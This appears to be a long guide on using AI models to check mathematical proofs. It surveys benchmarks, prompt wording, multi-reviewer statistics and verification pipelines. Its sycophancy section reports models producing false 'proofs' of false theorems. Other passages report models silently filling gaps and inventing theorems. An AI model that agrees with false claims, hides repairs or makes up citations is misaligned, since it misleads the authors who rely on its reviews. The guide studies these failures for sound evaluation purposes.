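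Some errors may escape every model, whatever the models are asked to do. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to various Claude, GPT and Gemini models and two commercial review tools. Seven errors escaped every system, all of them deletions, such as a missing statement that the paper reported all its measures. In a mathematical paper, the nearest equivalents would be a missing case or an unstated hypothesis, where there is no false sentence for the reviewer to find.

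### Another family or another run?

An author who wants one more review can run the same reviewer again or try a different one. Which is better depends partly on who wrote the proof. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had models from several families check one another's answers on nine sets of problems. They measured how much more often an answer was right once the checker had accepted it. This gain was largest when the checker came from another family and smallest when a model checked itself, and it shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. Checking helped most on mathematical and logical problems.

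Part of this may be an artefact, since a strong model checking itself starts from good answers and has less room to improve. But Lu and colleagues also found that stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families. That supports having Claude or Gemini check a GPT-written lemma before another GPT model does.

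Four studies allow a rough comparison of possible second reviewers. Besides Grayzel and Litvak, they include *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), which checked models' grades against human grades on 90 proofs, and Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude.

| Study and measure | One run | More runs of the same model | With other models added |
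|---|---|---|---|
| Grayzel: agreement with experts on pass or fail | 85% | 89% (three runs) | 90% (three models) |
| *Splicing Hints*: correlation with human grades | 0.56 | 0.73 (five runs) | above 0.80 (two Gemini models added) |
| Song: planted errors found | 37% | 43% (two runs) | 57% (one run each of Claude and GPT) |
| Litvak: planted errors found | 71% | no new errors (three runs) | 91% (all general-purpose models) |

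On proofs, most of the improvement came from running the same model repeatedly, which averages out its random errors. Both GPT-OSS in Grayzel's study and Nemotron, the small model in *Splicing Hints*, were inconsistent enough to benefit. Adding other models helped a little more, but some of that gain may have come because they were better graders. DeepSeek alone averaged 88% in Grayzel's test.

Song's results have the same difficulty. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found clearly more errors than two Claude reviews. Of the 145 errors for which Song had complete results, the mixed pair found 82 and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be chance. Both reviews in the mixed pair missed the same 65 of the 150 errors.

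Litvak's result is harder to explain by differences in ability, because the best single system scored 71, and weaker systems must have found another 20 errors that it missed. Using many systems also produces a lot to read. The general-purpose models in Litvak's results table made more than 3,200 comments on ten papers, including duplicates, and nobody checked how many were right.

A review by a model from another family probably adds more than a second run of the same model, provided the two models are about equally capable. If the new model is clearly weaker, a second run of the stronger one may be better. In Song's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a light and inexpensive model, found fewer errors per review than Claude did.

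### What agreement and disagreement tell the author

Agreement between reviewers is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. In the earlier example, 10 of 100 drafts are flawed, and the reviewer has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%. The next table adds a second reviewer with the same rates. In its last column, the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, and so do their false alarms.

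| Verdicts | Chance of a flaw if independent | Chance of a flaw if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| One passes, one rejects | 10% | 10% |
| Both reject | 64% | 40% |

With correlated reviewers, a second clean report lowers the chance of a flaw only from 2.7% to 1.8%. The remaining risk is much larger for machine-written proofs of hard problems. If half of those drafts are flawed, the chance of a flaw after two clean reports is 6% when the reviewers are independent and 14% when their correlation is 0.5.

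Where unanimity has been measured, it has also added less assurance than independent models would provide. When Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer, they were right 91% of the time. Nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. In Grayzel's study, experts failed 15% of the proofs that all three models passed, compared with 19% of those that DeepSeek passed, so the other two models' approval barely changed the odds. *JuryProbe* (2026), which studies models that check factual claims, therefore treats agreement to accept a claim as a possible false consensus and sends the risky cases to be checked against evidence.

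Agreement between models on an objection is also weaker evidence than it looks, because models can share a false belief about a theorem. In the fact-checking study with the Qwen and Gemma models, when two separate checks were both wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict about three times in five, compared with the one in three expected by chance. If Claude and GPT both object that a lemma needs a compactness assumption, the author should still look for a counterexample before adding the assumption.

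In the table, the chance of a flaw stays at 10% when the two reviewers disagree. Their verdicts cancel because these reviewers are as good at passing correct drafts as at rejecting flawed ones. But a rejection normally comes with a reason that the author can check. If GPT's objection to a lemma is right, the author can disregard Claude's approval of it.

For the same reason, an author shouldn't dismiss a flag because only one model raised it. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and a group of cheaper models as reviewers of research papers. Of the paragraphs that at least one of the three flagged, all three flagged only 32%. Taking a vote (discussed later) would discard many of the other flags unread, including any correct ones that only one model raised.

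## How much do the choice of model and the wording of the request matter?

The choice of model and the wording of the request can both change the verdict on the same proof, and the wording can matter more. When Naik and colleagues tested six models on olympiad proofs, the best and worst differed by about 11 percentage points on average, but one badly chosen request lowered a leading model's score by 27 points.

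### How proof-grading tests work

Researchers collect proofs, usually written by language models, and have experts mark them. A model then marks the same proofs without seeing the experts' marks, and the researchers count how often the two agree. Errors in the experts' marks make this result less reliable.

The largest of these collections, *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), contains 5,062 proofs of 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen former olympiad contestants labelled the proofs correct or incorrect. Two of them judged the same proof in about a tenth of cases, and they agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability *p*, two judges agree with probability (1 − *p*)² + *p*², so *p* is about 5%. Even a perfect reviewer would then agree with these labels only about 95% of the time.

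Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, released a finer-grained test, IMO-GradingBench, with 1,000 solutions to olympiad problems. Experts marked the solutions from 0 to 7, and these are sorted into four groups of roughly equal size: correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect. The "almost correct" solutions have only minor errors, so the detection rate depends on whether the researcher decides that a reviewer should pass them. Luong and colleagues used human marks for their main results because they did not consider automatic graders a full substitute.

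Experts agree less about research mathematics. In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians marked models' answers to research-level problems on a scale from 0 to 3. In a small check, two graders gave the same mark 56.2% of the time and came within one point 89.6% of the time. The marks were for progress on a problem, which leaves more room for opinion than correctness does. Still, the tests with the most reliable marks use mathematics unlike what most authors are writing.

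Other tests use proofs marked step by step. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts mark all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, which took more than 500 hours. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked support or depended on an earlier mistake.

### Weak reviewers approve almost everything

The next table compares eight models on two of these tests. The last column gives balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of correct solutions that the model accepts. A model that accepts every solution scores 50%, however many are flawed.

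| Model | Open Proof Corpus: agreement with human judges | Hard2Verify: balanced accuracy on whole solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 85.7% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 83.9% |
| o3 | 83.1% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 78.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 58.9% |

All these models are now old, but the table shows how much the choice can matter. GPT-5 came close to the 90.4% agreement between two human judges. On the Open Proof Corpus, where 64% of the proofs were flawed, GPT-4.1 scored lower than it would have by rejecting every proof.

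In *Hard2Verify*, the weaker models failed mainly by approving wrong steps. Pandit and colleagues' figures imply that Claude Sonnet 4 approved about 97% of the correct steps but caught only 44% of the wrong ones. GPT-4.1 caught about 14% of the wrong steps. In one solution, Gemini stated a general claim but proved it only for a single input. The human expert rejected the step, but an open model from ByteDance approved it without mentioning the gap.

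The effort setting matters too. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 61 out of 100 for marking steps at low effort and 75 at high effort, on a scale that penalises a reviewer for approving or rejecting nearly everything. Pandit and colleagues also found that taking a majority vote among up to 16 low-effort runs of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B barely helped. An author with a fixed budget may do better with one high-effort review than with many low-effort ones.

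An author with a new theorem has no official solution to give the reviewing model, but that may matter less than it seems. In Dekoninck and colleagues' test, showing models an official solution changed their accuracy by less than five points and made GPT-5 slightly worse. However, Ospanov and colleagues found poor agreement when models graded without a solution or marking scheme. The results may differ because a verdict of right or wrong depends less on a reference than an exact mark does.

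### A strict request can be worse than a weak model

Naik and colleagues varied both the model and the request. They tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each at low and high effort, and four smaller open models (two versions of GPT-OSS and two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5). The proofs came from IMO-GradingBench and two similar collections, and the models were given no official solutions. Where experts had marked proofs out of 7, only a 7 counted as correct. Each model judged the proofs under three requests: a brief, open-ended one; a strict one that required checking every step; and one based on a marking scheme.

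Balanced accuracy, averaged over the three requests, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort. The models differed more in consistency, which Naik and colleagues measured as the share of proofs that got the same verdict three times in a row. The smaller models were up to 25 points behind on this measure, so an author who gets a clean report from a small model might get a rejection by asking the same question again.

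On average, the smaller models also accepted flawed proofs 13.3 points more often than the two leading models did, while their false alarm rate differed by only 1.1 points.

With the strict request, by contrast, most models missed almost no flawed proofs but rejected many correct ones. Even a strong model, GPT-5.2 at high effort, lost 27 points of balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on flawed ones. If false alarms caused the whole drop, its false alarm rate must have risen by about 55 points. Naik and colleagues suspect that a reviewer who goes through a proof step by step can miss how the argument as a whole resolves an apparent gap.

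### What the twelve error-detection requests add

The twelve requests mentioned earlier came from an attempt to make GPT-OSS-120B less lenient. Naik and colleagues read its reviews of flawed proofs it had accepted and found two common failures. Sometimes it repeated the flawed reasoning and agreed with it, and sometimes it filled a gap in the proof with its own argument without mentioning the gap.

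The researchers then had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, search for requests that would prevent these failures. To check whether a request had led the model to the right error, they needed a description of what was wrong with each of the 140 flawed proofs. GPT-5 Mini wrote the descriptions using the official solutions, and the researchers checked 15 by hand. A separate call to GPT-OSS-120B compared each objection with the description for that proof.

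The search found a variety of requests. One tells the model to quote a few sentences, analyse them, and continue this way to the end of the proof. Another tells it to look for a small counterexample to every stated lemma. A third tells it to assume that the proof is wrong until it has checked every step and found it correct. The cleverest tells the model to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed any repair. Models tend to fill gaps in a proof without saying so, and this request uses that tendency to find the gaps.

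With GPT-OSS-120B, the twelve requests together missed only three of the known errors, but with Qwen3.5-35B they identified errors in only 90 of the 140 proofs. Wording tuned for one model may therefore not suit another. Even with the same model and proofs, the quoting request and the counterexample request led to opposite verdicts on 51% of the problems.

Naik and colleagues combined the instructions from a second set of requests, which they had tuned to accept correct proofs as well as reject flawed ones, into one long request. The combined request did about as well as an ordinary one. Sending the requests separately and counting the verdicts worked better but took twelve calls (the next section covers such procedures). An author who plans to send only one request should probably choose one clear method of checking instead of a long list of possible faults.

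### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what the user's message implies, even when it is false. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) measured this by asking models to prove false theorems.

The researchers started with more than 600 problems from competitions held in 2025. GPT-5 Mini used each problem's solution to write a false but plausible version. For example, one original problem was to find all functions that satisfy a certain equation, and the altered version was to prove that a nonzero solution exists, when none does. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad refined the wording and discarded versions that were meaningless or too easy to spot, which left 501 false theorems. A second researcher reviewed 100 of them and found two that were nearly trivial and one that might have been true.

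The models were asked to prove each false theorem. A response counted as sycophantic if the model missed the flaw and produced a supposed proof. The last two columns of the table cover only problems that originally asked for a proof, split by whether the model could solve the true version.

| Model | False theorems "proved" | When it could solve the original | When it could not |
|---|---|---|---|
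| GPT-5 | 28.5% | 20.8% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.1% | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Grok 4 | 43.0% | 41.0% | 44.8% |
| o4-mini | 46.3% | 37.1% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.1% | 57.3% | 70.5% |

A model might "prove" a false theorem because it tends to agree with the request or because it can't tell that the theorem is false. Petrov and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with Qwen3-4B, a small model that had "proved" 55.5% of the false theorems. When they asked it to prove the opposite of each one, it argued for the opposite 97.7% of the time. The request therefore largely determined which side the model argued for. Petrov and colleagues took this as clear evidence of sycophancy, but a model that couldn't tell which side was true could behave the same way. The higher rates on problems that most models couldn't solve suggest that failure to recognize false theorems is part of the cause.

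It helped to tell the models to check the statement before proving it. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell by 34 points and Qwen3-4B's by 12. Petrov and colleagues also had two Qwen models answer each problem 16 times and state their confidence, but keeping the most or the least confident answer made little difference. An author therefore probably learns little by asking the reviewing model how sure it is.

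The best current models do far better. Since March 2026, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues have run BrokenArXiv, a research-level version of this test (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026). Its newer editions use claims that recent papers have refuted, such as disproved conjectures. In the August edition, none of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses presented a false statement as proved. 77 responses identified the statement as false, and the other 91 stated that the model couldn't prove it. The request was gentler than in *BrokenMath*, since it asked the model to *try* to prove each claim, but earlier models regularly failed BrokenArXiv when it began.

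Other recent models still fail it. Gemini 4 Argon averaged 39.8% on the October edition, where a model that always reported that it had found no proof would have scored 66.7%. Given the scoring rules, at least 40% of Argon's responses must have contained a supposed proof of something false or changed the statement without disclosing it.

An author who writes "please confirm that my proof is correct" similarly pushes the model to agree. *BrokenMath* tested requests to prove a theorem, not requests to check a proof, so the size of the effect on a review is uncertain. It could be larger, because the author gives the model an argument to agree with. The risk is probably greatest for results that the model could not have proved itself, which is where the author most needs help. Approval in reply to such a request is weak evidence unless the model has a good record of rejecting false claims.

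### Three ways to ask about the same proof

Consider this made-up proof that the product of four consecutive integers is always divisible by 24:

> Among any four consecutive integers, one is divisible by 2, one by 3 and one by 4. So 2, 3 and 4 all divide the product. Therefore 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 divides the product.

The theorem is true, but the last step is wrong because 12 is divisible by 2, 3 and 4 but not by 24. A correct proof would use the fact that two of the four integers are even and one of those is divisible by 4, so 8 divides the product. Since 3 also divides it, 24 does too.

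A strong current model would probably catch such a simple slip however the author worded the request. The wording is more likely to matter for a harder proof with the same kind of flaw. The table shows the response each request tends to encourage, judging by the studies above.

| Request | Likely response | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| "Please confirm that this proof is correct." | Approval, perhaps with the missing argument about even numbers silently added | Accepting a flawed proof |
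| "Find the error in this proof." | The false last step, or a complaint that the first sentence needs a proof | Inventing an error in a correct proof, or stopping after the first problem |
| "Quote each sentence, then test whether it follows." | A check of all three sentences, with a test case such as 12 for the last | Treating every omitted detail as a gap |

The first request is risky here because the theorem is true. A model that can produce a correct proof can easily use it to fill gaps in the author's version without reporting them, as GPT-OSS-120B did.

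The second request implies that an error exists, and a similar hint made self-review more harmful in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Asking a model only for the first error can also work less well than asking it to mark every step. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 70.6% when asked to name the first wrong step, and 76.7% when it marked every step and the researchers took the first one marked wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 52.5% to 66.1%. Several weaker models did not improve, and some got worse on the stricter of the two measures.

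The third request makes it harder for a model to replace the author's argument with its own, because the author can compare the model's reading with the quoted words. The quotes also show which sentence each flag refers to. But strict step-by-step checking made GPT-5.2 reject so many correct proofs that the request should also say what counts as an error. Some of the requests in Naik and colleagues' second set do this by telling the model to ignore minor notation problems or accept gaps that a reader could easily fill.

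A neutral question can work well too. In *MathCoPilot*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 deliberately flawed proofs of two theorems about numerical methods for differential equations, and asked each model to decide whether the argument was correct and to locate the failure. Both models rejected both proofs and identified the decisive mistakes, such as treating the size of an error as a linear function. With only four trials and no correct proofs, the test can't measure how often the same request would cause false alarms.

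A reasonable request combines the neutral question with the quoting method:

> Decide whether this proof is correct. Quote each step, say what it relies on, and try to break it with a small example. Ignore gaps that a specialist could fill in a line or two. If the proof is correct, say so.

### The SNARG case

One of the best-known errors found by an AI reviewer was in a cryptography paper by Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev, originally titled *SNARGs for NP from LWE*. A SNARG, or succinct non-interactive argument, is a short certificate that a statement is true. For example, it can let anyone check the result of a long computation without repeating it. Previously, cryptographers could build SNARGs for the broad class of problems called NP only by using idealised models, assumptions that are hard to test, or methods too impractical to implement. Guan and Yogev claimed to need only learning with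 errors (LWE), a standard assumption that cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers. Other cryptographers celebrated the result, according to *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*, a blog post by the security auditing firm zkSecurity.

Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) describe in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* how a Gemini model found a fatal flaw. They had noticed that ordinary requests often led to superficial reviews of complex proofs, so they asked the model to write a review, criticise its findings for anything it had made up, and then refine the review. According to zkSecurity, the model went through this loop twice.

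The flaw was a mismatch between a definition and the construction meant to satisfy it. The construction uses random numbers to compress a long proof into a short digest, which the paper calls a shadow. The definition required that two valid proofs that look the same in a certain local view always have identical shadows, whatever the random numbers. The construction guaranteed this only with high probability. The security argument depended on the stronger property, because without it a cheat could search for the rare random numbers that make the shadows differ and use them to forge a certificate for a false statement.

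Woodruff and colleagues sent the finding to two cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, who confirmed that the main theorem's proof failed and noted that the model had also raised other, less relevant issues. Guan and Yogev accepted the criticism and added a note to their paper about the gap. They later withdrew the main claim but kept some other results. Both are co-authors of the Google report.

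The case shows that a model can find a deep error in new research that human readers had missed. The definition and the construction were in different sections, and each looked reasonable by itself, so a reviewer had to compare them to see the problem. But a single success can't show how much the repeated self-criticism contributed and how much the model did.

It also can't show how often the method works. zkSecurity asked whether the method would be reliable on a large sample of papers and how many false alarms it would raise, but tested neither. An exact repetition would be difficult for outsiders anyway, because Google has not released the specific model or the full instructions on rigour. In its own audits of computer code, zkSecurity found that a second pass seemed to work better with a different agent or model, though the firm was unsure whether the effect was real.

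An author can still try the method by asking for a review and then asking the model to recheck each finding. The first list is worth keeping, because the model may withdraw a correct objection along with the false ones.

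## How do multi-step review procedures work?

An author who pastes a long paper into one conversation may get a shallow review. A model can handle only a limited amount of text in a single call, including both the paper and its own working. Checking one difficult lemma can take thousands of words, so the model may not have room to check every proof properly.

Running the same request many times can give the author a long list of flags and still miss the critical error. In the earlier example from Jayaram and colleagues, ten runs produced about 100 flags. If each run has an independent 10% chance of finding the error, the chance that at least one of the ten finds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Reaching 95% would take 29 runs and about 290 flags. Several runs may also concentrate on the same pages and leave others almost unchecked.

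Multi-step procedures give each model call a narrower task and use later calls to filter what earlier calls found. The simplest procedure only counts verdicts.

### Counting votes

Suppose an author asks a model 16 times whether a proof is correct and gets a mixture of answers. One rule is to reject the proof if any call rejects it. But if each call has a 5% chance of rejecting a correct proof, this rule rejects the proof 56% of the time. The opposite rule is to reject a proof only if all 16 calls reject it. If each call has a 90% chance of rejecting a flawed proof, this rule passes the proof 81% of the time. Most voting schemes set a threshold between these two.

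Nie and colleagues compared these rules on FirstProof-Eval, a set of 94 solutions to problems from First Proof. In that project, mathematicians release unpublished problems from their own research to test AI systems. The rules used verdicts from GPT-OSS-120B and were allowed to reject at most 5% of the valid solutions. Rejecting a solution on a single vote exceeded this limit. Rejecting only when all 16 votes were against a solution caught 29.8% of the invalid solutions, and the best threshold caught 35.9%.

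As with the Putnam proofs described earlier, adding votes eventually stopped helping, and 64 votes did no better than 16. Voting estimates how often the model rejects a proof, and extra votes only make that estimate more precise. If the model rejects a subtly flawed proof 30% of the time and an unusual but correct one 50% of the time, a thousand votes will still rank the flawed proof higher. Improving on this requires calls that do different things.

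### Dividing the paper

Google's Paper Assistant Tool divides the review by subject. A first model call, the segmenter, groups the pages into segments by theme, such as theory or experiments. Segments can overlap, and their pages don't have to be consecutive. In principle, a definition on page 4 and a construction on page 25 that depends on it can go to the same reviewer. The flaw in the SNARG paper was a mismatch between a definition and a construction.

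The segmenter also sets how much computation each segment gets based on its density and complexity, so a long technical proof gets more than an introduction. Other calls then review the segments, each with the whole paper as context. These calls use either another of Google's pipelines or an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, the company's system for long reasoning.

The last call merges the reports. It needs web search to check that the theorems they cite exist, because a reviewer model can make up a theorem and then flag the draft for contradicting it.

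Jayaram and colleagues give an example from a paper on dual Banach spaces, a topic in functional analysis. The paper claimed that certain maps between spaces never increase size, in a strong technical sense. A single Gemini call accepted the claim, but the tool built a counterexample that exposed a fatal gap in the proof of the main theorem.

The tool also found many more known errors than a single call did, as the next section describes. But the comparison covered only the complete tool and a single call, so it can't show whether the improvement came from the segments, the larger budget or the final check.

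The final check uses web search, which can show that a theorem doesn't exist but usually can't settle whether a new argument is valid. Authors who tried the tool complained most often about wrong dates, misread PDF files and claims that a correct proof was wrong. Google later addressed the first two problems with better search and file reading, but was still working on the third.

### Proposing errors, then checking them

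OSVerify, which Nie and colleagues released in October 2026, uses about half of its computation to check its own objections. Its design assumes that confirming a specific error is easier than finding one, because a reviewer can confirm a proposed error by answering one question instead of searching the whole proof.

The program splits the solution in two at a natural boundary, then splits each half again unless it is too small. This gives up to seven overlapping pieces: the whole solution, two halves and four quarters. For each piece, a model call known as the error proposer receives the problem, the full solution and the piece to focus on. It lists possible errors, quotes the text in question, and explains why the step fails and how the failure affects the result. Only the call that reviews the whole solution may report it as incomplete, since a fragment will almost always look incomplete.

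A separate call, the error validator, then considers one proposed error at a time with the full solution in view. It gives one of three labels:

- *Not real*: the objection misreads the solution or is itself wrong.
- *Minor*: the objection is right, but the solution survives it.
- *Substantial*: the objection is right and is a good reason to reject the solution.

Nie and colleagues found an illustrative error while rechecking the labels in *Hard2Verify*. The problem concerns a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. One solution claimed that every cut must run all the way across the large rectangle. This is false for a 2 × 2 square divided into a 2 × 1 rectangle across the top and two unit squares below, because the cut between the unit squares stops halfway up.

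A validator would first check that the counterexample obeys the rule about corners. It does, because the point where the cut stops is a corner of only the two unit squares. The validator would then check whether the false claim matters. The rest of the solution relies on that claim, so the error is substantial. The experts who built the test had marked this solution as correct, along with four others that turned out to be flawed.

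OSVerify asks the validator about each proposed error 16 times and records the share of "substantial" answers. The score for the whole solution is the highest of these shares:

score = max over proposed errors *e* of P(validator labels *e* substantial).

A solution's score is the highest share of "substantial" votes that any proposed error receives, or zero if no errors are proposed. If three proposed errors get 1, 3 and 15 "substantial" votes out of 16, the score is 15/16. The maximum makes more sense than an average because a single fatal error invalidates a proof. The program rejects the solution if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

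Taking the maximum raises the risk of rejecting a correct proof, since every false objection is another chance to do so. If a correct proof receives ten false objections and the validator has a 2% chance of wrongly confirming each one, the procedure rejects the proof about 18% of the time. The validator is therefore instructed to treat a false rejection as worse than a missed error.

### Does checking a named error really work better?

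Nie and colleagues tested their assumption by having GPT-OSS-120B judge both whole solutions and named errors on FirstProof-Eval, with 15 votes per decision. They scored the votes by AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For whole solutions, AUROC is the chance that a random invalid solution gets more votes for rejection than a random valid one. For named errors, it is the chance that a random substantial error gets more "substantial" votes than a random objection that is minor or not real. The model scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on named errors.

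The two scores are hard to compare directly because human experts decided which solutions were valid, while GPT-6 Astra decided which proposed errors were substantial. If two OpenAI models make some of the same mistakes, the second score will be too high. Some of the false objections may also have been easy to dismiss.

The detection rates for whole solutions are better evidence, because people checked the labels. The next table gives the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. All methods used GPT-OSS-120B.

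| Method | Putnam problems | *Hard2Verify* | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Voting, 16 calls | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

A zero means the method could stay within the limit only by accepting everything. With GPT-5 Mini instead of GPT-OSS-120B, voting caught 42.6% of the invalid solutions in FirstProof-Eval and OSVerify caught 60.0%.

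For the last row, the researchers trained the validator further on 1,687 proposed errors from competition problems, rewarding it for correct labels. This helped a lot on the Putnam problems but only a little on FirstProof-Eval. One possible reason is that the validator learned partly to recognise the style of an official solution. All the valid Putnam solutions were official, while language models had written the invalid ones, and much of the training material came from other Putnam problems.

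Training did not help on *Hard2Verify*, where the untrained validator already confirmed nearly every real error that the proposer found. The proposer missed the flaw in about 15% of the invalid solutions, and the validator can't confirm an error that the proposer hasn't raised.

The developers deliberately used weak base models to imitate working on problems that a model cannot reliably solve, as one of them explains in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026). This is a sensible way to prepare for harder mathematics, but it does not show how much a current model would gain on the same test.

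The researchers also chose each threshold after seeing the test results, which inflates the results for both voting and OSVerify. FirstProof-Eval has only 35 valid solutions, so a 5% limit allows just one false rejection, and a single unusual proof can move the threshold a lot. As a check, the researchers set thresholds on 100 other valid Putnam solutions and applied them to the Putnam test. OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones. Voting rejected nothing, because no threshold was strict enough to meet the 5% limit. OSVerify's advantage therefore doesn't depend on choosing the threshold afterwards, at least on these problems.

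### What a better filter saves

A filter like this is most useful when a model has produced many candidate proofs and a person has time to read only some of them. Let *v* be the share of candidates that are valid, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The average number of candidates the person must read for each valid one that gets through is

1 + (1 − *v*)(1 − *d*) / (*v*(1 − *f*)).

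The 1 stands for the valid proof, and the fraction is the number of invalid proofs that get through for each valid one that does. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidates are valid and that each filter wrongly rejects 5% of valid proofs. With the detection rates from FirstProof-Eval, the formula gives the following results.

| Filter | Valid proofs passed | Invalid proofs passed | Proofs read per valid one |
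|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Voting | 9.5 | 57.7 | 7.1 |
| OSVerify | 9.5 | 37.8 | 5.0 |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 9.5 | 33.9 | 4.6 |

With OSVerify, the reader has to read about two fewer proofs to find each valid one than with voting. If half of the candidates were valid, OSVerify would only reduce the number of proofs read per valid one from 1.7 to 1.4. An author choosing among dozens of machine-written attempts at a lemma therefore has much more to gain than an author with one carefully checked draft.

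The formula doesn't count the valid proofs that the filter discards. A filter with a 90% detection rate and a 50% false alarm rate would need only 2.8 readings per valid proof, but it would discard half of the valid proofs. When valid proofs are rare, it could discard the only one. Nie and colleagues therefore set a limit on false alarms before comparing detection rates.

### Rewriting the proof in blocks

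*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, from May 2026, describes a program that, unlike OSVerify, rewrites the proof before checking it. Every lemma in the rewritten proof states exactly what it assumes and what it concludes, as in proof assistants such as Lean. The rewritten proof is still in ordinary mathematical English, so the program can handle subjects that proof assistants don't yet cover.

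A model turns the proof into a series of blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. Each block also lists the other results it uses and any assumptions it inherits from a larger result. The dependencies must not form a loop, since that would be circular reasoning.

Another call compares the rewrite with the original and sends back any block that changes the meaning. Further calls then check the blocks one at a time, assuming the earlier results are correct and checking only whether each block's argument proves its conclusion. A final call, the calibrator, checks the objections against the original proof to determine which are real. The program can repeat the process several times and reject the proof if any run finds an error.

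The main benefit is that each check stays short however long the proof is. The researchers give the example of a flawed solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. An early step showed that a set could not contain both *d* and −*d*. A later lemma treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement and not the second. In a long solution, it is easy to remember the early result as stronger than it was. The rewrite put the exact wording of that result next to the argument that misused it, and the checker caught the mistake.

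The program did better than a plain reviewer in three tests, by different amounts. On *Hard2Verify*, both found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, but the program flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error, the program found more of the known errors than the plain reviewer, but it still missed roughly 40% of them after eight runs. In this test, naming the right lemma counted as finding the error, even if the objection to it was wrong.

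The third test used 16 proofs from First Proof in which referees had described 24 errors. Here an objection counted only if it identified the actual mistake. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, one run of the program found 66% of the errors and a plain review found 54%, a difference of about three errors. Precision was almost the same, at 77% and 76%.

The model may also repair a gap as it rewrites, which hides the error, or introduce a mistake the author didn't make. The instructions forbid both, but if the rewrite still fails the comparison after a few attempts, the program uses it anyway. The calibrator then has to separate the author's errors from those introduced by the rewriting. The program depends heavily on this step. When the researchers told the calibrator to accept every objection from the block checks, the program did worse on *Hard2Verify* than the plain reviewer.

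### Making the reviewer fill in the steps

A reviewer model often fills a gap in a proof without mentioning it, as GPT-OSS-120B did in Naik and colleagues' study. Sun's June 2026 method requires the model to write out the missing argument. If the model can't expand a step into a detailed derivation that follows the author's reasoning, the step may contain an error.

Every step in the proof starts as "open". To mark a step "verified", the model has to sort everything it uses into three groups: statements from the proof, results from outside it, and routine facts. The model must record each outside result in a ledger, with a proof or a precise source, and check that the result applies in this setting. To mark a step "flawed", the model has to identify a specific problem, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem. A separate check then determines whether the problem is a real error or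 a quibble, and can reopen the step.

The program accepts a proof when every step is verified and rejects it when it confirms a flaw. It also rejects a proof after five attempts in a row without progress, so a rejection may simply mean that the model couldn't justify a step.

Sun tested the method on 21 proofs of First Proof problems, 11 valid and 10 invalid. The reviewer had to reject each invalid proof and locate an actual error in it. The figures are averages over three trials.

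| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) | Total correct (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4, whole proof | 7.3 | 8 | 15.3 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| The full method | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The full method caught every invalid proof, one more than Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, caught by reading one sentence at a time. But it also rejected one more valid proof, so it judged no more proofs correctly overall. With so few proofs, these differences could be due to chance.

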